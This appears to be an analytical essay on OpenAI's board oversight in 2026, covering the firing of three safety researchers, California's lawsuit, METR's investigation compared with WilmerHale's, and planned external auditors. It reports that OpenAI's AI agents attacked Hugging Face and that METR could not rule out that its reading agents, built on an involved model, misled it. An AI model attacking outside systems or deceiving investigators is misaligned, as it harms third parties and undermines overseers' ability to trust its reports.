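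OpenAI wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not disclose what the three researchers had shared or with whom.

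Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quoted Korbak as saying that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, the three researchers said that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They wrote that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

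Balesni had been working with other AI companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both sides could be partly right. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was making its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so someone could have overstepped them while trying to do the job properly. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information. But OpenAI, like the prior board in its 2023 statement about Altman, announced a loss of trust without giving outsiders a way to judge whether it was justified.

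The law may not help the researchers much. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside their company, but he knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety group (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

The legal position is only part of the board's problem. Its safety committee depends on employees and outside investigators to learn what managers overlook or would rather not mention. If staff now think that talking to METR can get them fired, the committee will hear less. Riley recalled that OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers.

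The three dismissed employees sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups. The committee does not appear to have replied publicly. It could have examined the evidence against the three and asked METR what Korbak had told it, while leaving the decision to dismiss them with management.

The letter also mentions rumours about a shared "board-level memo", an accusation the three say OpenAI never put to them. If the case did involve the directors' own papers, the board was not neutral, which would have been a good reason to have an outsider check the findings.

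### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena for evidence around the start of October, Nolan reported.

Bonta also supervises the Foundation as a charity, which puts its directors in an awkward position. Their duty is to the mission, so they might agree with the state that the safeguards were inadequate. But nine of the eleven also sit on the board of the business that ran the tests, and saying so could help the state win a case over decisions made while they were overseeing that business.

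Separate lawyers for the Foundation would help, because the business's lawyers will try to defeat the claim. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to disclose whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyers. There was no clear public answer by early December, and the Foundation's directors do not appear to have taken a position of their own on the lawsuit.

### How METR's investigation compares with WilmerHale's

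OpenAI was much more open about the outside investigation of its AI agents than about the review of its chief executive. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a long report on the Hugging Face attack on the same day that OpenAI published its own.

| | WilmerHale, 2024 | METR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The firing and the events around it | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
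| Time | Three months | Six days on OpenAI's premises |
| Payment | OpenAI was the paying client | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Evidence | More than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Control of the text | OpenAI published its own summary | METR wrote the report, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
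| What the public got | About 400 words | 91 pages |
| Limits explained | No | Yes, at length |

METR's access had serious gaps. It could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, and it had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems itself. The material was so extensive that METR relied on AI agents to read most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR wrote that it could not rule out that the agents had misled it. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators in a thorough inquiry to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data.

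But METR could complain about these gaps. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. After METR pointed out problems with its data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them far more transcripts. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

METR also disclosed its own incentives. It needs good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that this had influenced some of its decisions about wording and emphasis, though it stood by its conclusions. WilmerHale depends on corporate clients and may have felt similar pressure, but its lawyers have said nothing publicly about it.

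The comparison is too favorable to OpenAI in one respect. METR was investigating software, and its findings could embarrass executives without accusing any of them of lying. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

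METR therefore did not investigate which executives had ignored warnings or what the directors had known. WilmerHale's review did examine the conduct of OpenAI's leaders, but it did not produce a detailed public report, as METR's inquiry did. OpenAI has not yet allowed an outside inquiry that did both.

### Whom will the new auditors report to?

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to hire external auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Reuters. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

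Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what to measure the companies against.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's auditors will report to Altman, the board or the government. Financial auditing offers a precedent. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been too close to the managers whose accounts it was checking. After Enron collapsed, Congress made the audit committees of listed companies responsible for hiring, paying and supervising their auditors. Executives still answer the auditors' questions, but they are not supposed to be able to replace an auditor because of those questions.

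OpenAI could do the same by having Kolter's committee choose the auditors and receive their reports directly. The committee would then have its first substantial source of information that did not depend on management. If a manager hires the auditors instead, the directors may see only a summary, as most of them apparently did with the WilmerHale review. If the reports go only to the government, officials would have a better view of OpenAI than its board has.

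According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. That would address many of METR's complaints about access, but the evaluators would not be independent if Altman could end their contract.

### Quiet influence or little influence?

A board can be effective without public fights. Directors usually settle disagreements in private, and a chief executive who knows what they will refuse may never propose it. Kolter's testimony and Altman's departure from the safety committee are consistent with OpenAI's board working this way. The board also recruited Christiano, who was openly worried about the company's direction and put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15 percent over three years. Still, he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the board and OpenAI's leaders took the issue.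 This was a new director's first impression, but he had little reason to flatter them.

The less generous reading is that the directors can influence Altman only when he is willing to listen. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thought the new directors were pushing the company harder to make money for investors. After the Hugging Face attack, Marcus argued that OpenAI should replace its management and assumed the board would do nothing. These are commentators' opinions, but the public evidence does not contradict them. Altman is not known to have fought any of the board's decisions, and a strong board might have questioned him openly about the exit agreements and the ignored warnings.

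The directors also know that the board that fired Altman lost control of the company within days, and that most of its members lost their seats. To fire him again, the directors would need a successor whom staff and investors could accept. Fidji Simo's departure as an executive left one fewer obvious candidate.

The staff may not react as they did in 2023, however. Hundreds have asked for a slower pace, and some have warned executives about safety. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe how staff got their way with Greg Brockman, Altman's closest ally. If the directors could show employees a serious safety failure and explain why they held Altman responsible, the staff might listen to them as they never listened to the prior board. But employees' shares are worth far more than they were in 2023, and a leadership crisis would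 put a stock market listing at risk.

The board probably has some influence over when OpenAI releases its models. Kolter described this influence under oath, and the committee's powers are fairly clear. The case that the board can check Altman himself is much weaker, because it rests mainly on private conversations that may or may not have taken place and on a power to fire him that the new directors have never used.
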